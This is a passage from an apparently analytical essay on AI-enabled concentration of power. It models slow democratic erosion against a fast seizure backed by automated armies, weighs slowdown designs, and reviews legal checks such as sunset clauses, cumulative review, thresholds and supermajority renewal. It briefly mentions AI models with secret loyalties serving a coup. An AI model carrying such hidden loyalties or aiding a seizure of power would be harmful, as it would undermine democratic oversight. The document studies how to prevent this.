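| 17% of slow episodes become entrenched | 6% | 14% |
| 44% become entrenched | 15% | 14% |
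| 44%, and slow exposure lasts 40 years | 24% | 14% |
| 44%, and the yearly chance of a fast seizure is 2% | 15% | 6% |
| 44%, and people reverse half of all fast seizures | 15% | 7% |

With the original yearly chances, the risks from slow erosion and a fast seizure are equal if about 43% of episodes of erosion become entrenched. Slow erosion has to begin and then survive years of attempts to reverse it, whereas the basic calculation assumes that a fast seizure can't be reversed. We have some evidence on how often democracies recover from ordinary backsliding, but none on whether people could reverse a seizure by someone with an automated army.

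The risk from slow progress also takes longer to materialise. At the less favourable rates, only about 8 of the 15 percentage points would come from countries where power was entrenched by the twentieth year, and the rest from episodes still unresolved then.

The comparison understates the risk from fast progress because it stops counting that risk after three years. A democracy that survived those years would still face slow erosion for the other 17. If the yearly rates of erosion stayed the same, the total risk from fast progress over 20 years would be about 18% with the better chance of recovery and 25% with the worse one, making it more dangerous than slow progress in both cases. Fast progress could still be safer if a narrow escape frightened legislators into strengthening the checks, or if slow progress gave leaders many more opportunities than the 2% rate accounts for.

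### When slow erosion comes first

Slow erosion and a fast seizure can happen in the same country. Forethought notes that AI may help a head of state remove important checks before the army adopts autonomous weapons, so the leader would face less opposition when demanding that the weapons obey him personally. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that seizures of power might often come at the end of a long, messy process. By then, the institutions could be completely different, so plans to protect today's government from a coup might no longer apply.

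Suppose there is a 15% chance that a democracy is already eroding when the dangerous three years begin, which is close to what the less favourable rates imply after 20 years. If its checks are intact, the chance of a seizure of power is 5% a year, as before, or 14% over the three years. If they have eroded, the chance is 15% a year, or 39% over the three years. The overall risk therefore rises from 14% to about 18%, and almost a third of that 18% comes from cases in which erosion had already begun.

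A rapid advance could also worsen existing erosion without a coup. It might cause a series of emergencies, and in the court model described earlier, judges who expect more frequent emergencies allow larger claims of executive power.

Fast progress can lead to slow erosion too. A company might have much better AI than its rivals for only a year but use that year to sign contracts with most government departments. Even if its rivals then caught up technically, vendor lock-in could prevent them from replacing it.

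Measures against a gradual concentration of power are also useful if one expects fast AI progress. For example, a legislature that can inspect government AI and withhold money is harder to get around in a crisis. Measures against sudden seizures of power, such as searching AI models for secret loyalties, help less when power concentrates gradually.

### What a slowdown would do to power

A slowdown of the kind Amodei called for in September 2026 would affect who holds power, and the effect would depend on its design.

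If every company halved its pace, a rival that had been six months behind would be a year behind, so a speed limit would preserve the leader's advantage. If instead no company could go beyond a certain level of capability until it met a safety standard, rivals could catch up while the leader waited. But a standard that only rich companies could afford to meet would protect them from newcomers.

Delay also lengthens exposure to slow erosion. In the invented example, delaying the three dangerous years by five years adds about 1.6 percentage points of risk at the better recovery rates and 4.2 at the worse ones. To offset this, the delay would have to reduce the yearly chance of a fast seizure from 5% to about 4.5% in the first case or 3.6% in the second. That seems achievable if legislatures and courts use the time to improve their oversight. If they don't, the delay could increase the total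 risk.

Someone also has to decide when companies may continue and check that they comply. 80,000 Hours warns that government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so. A president who could decide which companies may train new models would have a powerful way to punish critics. If companies agreed on the pace themselves instead, a few executives would be making a decision that affects everyone.

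The most centralised way to control the pace would be to merge the leading projects into one. 80,000 Hours concedes that a sole developer would face no competitive pressure to neglect safety. But a merger would also create the large lead and small group of controllers that the fast route depends on. Forethought recommends against a single project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly object that restricting powerful AI to a few organisations would concentrate power and leave society exposed if one of them failed.

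Davidson thinks a single project could still be safer than the present arrangement if its designers took great care to prevent coups. He told AXRP that very little currently restrains AI companies or stops the executive from demanding AI without safeguards. But he expects several regulated projects would be safer than one.

International control would prevent one country from deciding alone, but it would require a new institution that could itself become too powerful. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that she doubts people could design such a body well from scratch. She and the philosopher William MacAskill favour a model based on Intelsat, the international organisation that managed a global satellite network. Under this model, an international body would govern AI development but contract the work out to several companies with similar capabilities. She adds that this would work only if there is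 no very large burst of AI-driven progress, which could put one company far ahead of the others.

Any of these arrangements would need inspectors with inside access to the companies. The public might not see everything the inspectors found, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment show. Companies have good reasons to keep some technical details secret. But if only the executive branch received the full reports, a slowdown would give it yet another advantage over the legislature and the courts.

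## Rules that stop small steps from adding up

Even a legislature that saw every inspector's report could approve a series of small steps that add up to a change it would never have approved at once. Suppose software decides 10% of a benefits agency's cases, and each year the agency asks to raise that share by 6 percentage points. A committee that objects only to increases of 10 points or more will approve every request. After ten years software will decide 70% of the cases, although the committee might well have refused a single request for the whole increase.

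The committee's mistake is comparing each request with last year's level. If it compared every request with the original 10%, it would see the total change. That may not be enough, because a reviewer who sees where the steps lead may still approve them for fear of losing flexibility in an emergency, as the court does in Howell and colleagues' model. Rules can also make approval temporary or set in advance what happens if nobody acts.

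### Expiry dates

A sunset clause ends a power on a fixed day unless the legislature renews it. The power's supporters therefore have to win a vote to keep it, even if nobody has discovered an abuse.

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. They also collected messages from Americans in contact with those targets, and the FBI could search those messages. Congress passed the section in 2008 and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) notes that every renewal set a new expiry date, and that Congress has generally used renewals to amend the law.

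The amendments have both restricted and expanded the power. In 2024 Congress tightened oversight of searches involving politicians, religious organisations and the media, and removed the government's option to resume collecting messages that merely mention a target. But it also extended the power to information about drug trafficking, and to more kinds of companies with access to communications equipment. The 2024 law made 56 changes, and two years later supporters and critics disagreed about how to interpret the resulting figures, according to CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain* (2026).

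A deadline can favour renewal, because legislators fear blame if an attack follows a lapse. Before a 2026 deadline to renew surveillance powers, Representative Mike Flood said he feared "there will be blood on our hands", as Fox News' *FISA showdown* reports. In April the House blocked both a five-year and an 18-month extension. Shortly after 2 a.m. it agreed to a ten-day extension by voice vote, which leaves no record of how each member voted, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate extends surveillance powers until April 30 after longer renewal collapsed* (2026).

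After another short extension, the House rejected a further one by 218 votes to 198, and section 702 expired on 12 June. Privacy concerns were only part of the reason. Engadget's *Congress lets decades-old spying law lapse amid Trump's controversial DNI nomination* reports that Congress had been close to a three-year renewal until President Trump announced that he would put Bill Pulte, a political ally with no intelligence experience, in charge of the intelligence agencies. Democrats feared that Pulte would use the data against the president's opponents. Without that appointment, Congress would probably have renewed the power again. The expiry date still mattered, because it let legislators act on their distrust when they had new reason for it.

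The lapse hardly affected the surveillance. Court orders issued under section 702 remain valid until they expire. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the existing orders allow collection until 17 March 2027. In November the new director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of communications collected, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*.

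A president might also try to replace an expired law with an executive order. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) describes a June letter in which two Republican committee chairs urged the administration to draft one, "if necessary", to fill the gap. If courts accepted such an order, the power would have moved from a law that Congress controls to the president's sole authority because the law expired.

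Legislators can judge a renewal only if they know how agencies have used the power. In March 2026 the court that oversees section 702 reportedly found that FBI search filters bypassed approvals and records the law requires. The government had to publish the opinion or a summary by 13 September, but had released neither by late October, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. In 2025 the FBI had closed an office that monitored abuses, as Mother Jones' *Top intelligence Democrat says GOP should renew spy program* (2026) notes.

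After Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms, the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees urged Congress to renew section 702 before the new members arrived. One of them, Senator Mark Warner, said this would require attaching it to a larger bill. More than two dozen advocacy groups objected, according to Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew*. If the larger bill were the annual defence bill, a member could vote against the surveillance only by voting against the defence bill too. Congress would then have met its deadline without voting separately on whether to continue the surveillance. The law remained lapsed on 20 November.

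American states have used expiry dates far more widely. In 1976 Colorado passed a law that would close state agencies unless the legislature renewed them, and most other states soon adopted something similar. About a dozen later repealed or suspended their laws, partly because the reviews took a lot of work and closed few important agencies. When most renewals pass, an expiry date alone is a weak barrier against accumulation. If each renewal has a 90% chance of passing, a power has a 59% chance of surviving five of them. The reviews may still be useful, since legislators may keep an agency because it works, or improve it before renewing it.

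### Cumulative review

In a cumulative review, an independent body adds up all the changes since a fixed starting point. A law can require this every few years, so nobody has to ask for it.

Germany has come close to doing this for surveillance. In *BVerfGE 125, 260* (2010), the Federal Constitutional Court held that storing everyone's telecommunications traffic data for six months was not in itself unconstitutional. But the court has repeatedly warned that the state's powers must not add up to near-total surveillance of society, according to heise online's *Monitoring*. A judge considering one law cannot easily tell how close the combined powers are to that limit, so in 2024 the government commissioned researchers at a Max Planck institute to work it out.

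The Max Planck Society's *What is the current state of Germany’s security laws?* (2025) describes a study that found 3,228 surveillance powers in federal and state law. The researchers scored each power for its safeguards and for its intrusiveness, such as how secret it was and whether it affected bystanders. Most were moderately intrusive. But the researchers could not calculate how much surveillance took place, because the intelligence services gave them no figures, citing secrecy, and many other agencies kept no usable records. The ministries published the study without comment, and the next government's coalition agreement did not mention continuing it.

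The institute has continued anyway. The Max Planck Society's *A Tool for Democratic Transparency* (2026) describes the institute's online database, which covers 5,256 powers and which the researchers plan to update every year. The two counts may not cover the same things, so the higher number is not evidence that German surveillance powers grew by more than half. To measure change, a reviewer has to keep both the starting point and the counting method fixed.

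Counting laws also misses changes in what agencies can do under them. Heise online notes that storing internet connection data affected only part of the population when Germans first debated it, but now affects almost everyone. AI can also expand the effect of an existing law. The groups opposing the renewal of section 702 argued that AI makes it cheaper to compile and analyse Americans' data, so renewing the law unchanged could still give the government more power than the original did. A good baseline would therefore record how many people agencies searched for and what they did with the results.

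Environmental law has a longer history of cumulative review. American regulations from 1978 required agencies to consider the combined effect of "individually minor but collectively significant actions". An agency approving a factory's discharge into a river, for example, also had to consider discharges from other factories. But if the agency used the river's present condition as the baseline, it could leave out decades of pollution.

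The White House withdrew those regulations in 2025. In December 2026, President Trump also signed a law that limits who can challenge projects on environmental grounds and makes it harder for courts to block them (Neenan, 2026, *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects*). Reviewers of government AI would face similar pressure once their findings began to delay projects. The German researchers have avoided that pressure so far, but their findings don't oblige anyone to act.

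### Thresholds set in advance

Legislators can set a limit on change in advance and require a vote when an agency reaches it. The United States has had a rule of this kind for weapons costs since 1982. If a weapon's unit cost rises far enough above the estimate, the Pentagon must notify Congress. After a larger rise, the programme ends unless the defence secretary certifies that it is essential and that no cheaper alternative would do. The Pentagon could once avoid these requirements by revising the estimate, so in 2006 Congress made it compare costs with the original estimate as well.

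This rule has often changed how the Pentagon manages projects, but it has rarely led to a cancellation. In 2024 the Pentagon certified that the Sentinel nuclear missile programme should continue, although its expected cost had risen by 81%. Congress usually accepts the Pentagon's explanations. The rule's weakness is that the department that wants the weapon also decides whether to certify it.

A threshold for the benefits agency could avoid that weakness:

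| Part of the rule | Draft |
|---|---|
| Measure | The share of decisions against claimants each year that took effect before an official had examined the evidence |
| Who measures it | An auditor who answers to the legislature, using 1,000 randomly chosen cases |
| Baseline | 10%, the level when the law passed, which the agency cannot revise |
| Trigger | An estimate of 35% or more |
| Deciding body | The legislature, in a recorded vote on this question alone, within 90 days |
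| Default if nobody acts | The agency automates nothing more and brings the share below 35% within six months |

If the agency adds 6 points a year, it reaches 34% in the fourth year and 40% in the fifth, when the legislature has to vote. Because the auditor checks only a sample, an agency that stopped at 34% would still have about a one-in-four chance of an estimate that triggers the vote. This gives the agency a reason to stop earlier or to ask for approval before it has to.

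The agency could still get around the rule by automating every accusation of fraud, where mistakes do the most harm, and having officials handle enough trivial cases to keep the overall share low. To address this, the law could set a separate limit for each type of case. Officials could also open each file for a few seconds so that it counted as examined. To test whether they had really checked the software's answers, the auditor could have experienced caseworkers decide some of the cases again without seeing those answers.

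The auditor may also come under the control of the people she audits. President Trump's dismissal of inspectors general shows how quickly an executive can remove watchdogs when it has the power to. An auditor whom only the legislature can remove is safer, but not if the president's party controls the legislature. That party could also approve any level of automation when the vote came.

Even then, the vote would be public. The move from 34% to 35% is no more harmful than the one before it, but the law would have made it a clear line, which helps people resist together. Any number is somewhat arbitrary, but legislators can agree on one more easily before they know which party will be in power when the agency reaches it.

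Similar thresholds could cover other small steps. For example, a law could require a vote before any office can search the records of more than three departments together, or once one company's models handle more than half of the government's casework. A vote on the supplier would be little use unless the government had kept an alternative ready.

### Defaults that favour reversal

A simple majority can renew most expiring powers, so an expiry date does little to limit a leader who controls the legislature. A stronger rule ends the power unless a supermajority renews it.

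South Africa's constitution has such a rule for states of emergency. An emergency ends after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, for at most three months at a time. A majority of members can approve the first extension, but every later one needs 60%. The governing party held less than 60% of the seats when the Covid-19 pandemic began, so a second extension would have needed votes from other parties.

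The government instead declared a state of disaster under an ordinary law, which let a minister extend it a month at a time without a vote. It lasted just over two years. The government may have had good reasons for this choice, because a state of disaster does not allow it to suspend constitutional rights. But the case shows that a strict rule for one power achieves little if a minister can do much the same under another.

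American law on national emergencies has nearly the opposite default. An emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, so the person who uses the powers also decides whether to keep them. Presidents of both parties have renewed the emergency over Iran, declared in 1979, for more than 45 years. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but the president can veto that, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. In 2019 both chambers voted to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the measure and the emergency stayed in force.

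The main objection to supermajority renewal is that a minority could end a power that most people want, or demand something unrelated for its votes. Politicians already make such demands when renewal needs only a simple majority. President Trump, for example, said he would oppose renewing section 702 unless Congress also passed his elections bill. If renewal needed 60% of the votes, more groups could do the same. Legislators who worried about this might avoid expiry dates, or give new powers much longer terms.

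A supermajority rule also doesn't stop a party that has a supermajority, as Fidesz did. Fidesz used such rules to protect its own changes, by putting many of them in "cardinal laws" that later parliaments could amend only with two-thirds of the votes. The rule disperses power only if a supermajority is needed to keep a power, and not to take it back. It probably also has to be in the constitution, because a simple majority can usually repeal an ordinary law.

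Letting an AI system's authority lapse must also be practical. If the benefits agency has dismissed its caseworkers, ending the software's authority would stop people's payments, so legislators would renew it whatever they thought of the software. The law would have to make the agency keep enough trained staff to take the work back, which would reduce the savings from automation.

### What the EU's AI Act contains

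The European Union's AI Act has provisions similar to an expiry date and a threshold, but they would do little to stop a government from gradually delegating more. The act lets the European Commission change some of its details, such as the list of high-risk uses, without a new law. This authority lasts for five years from August 2024, then renews automatically for another five unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object.

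The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. The developer then has to assess and reduce the model's dangers, but reaching the threshold does not trigger a vote. Because the threshold depends on the computing power used in training rather than on how many decisions a government hands over to AI, a ministry could delegate nearly all its casework to smaller models without reaching it.
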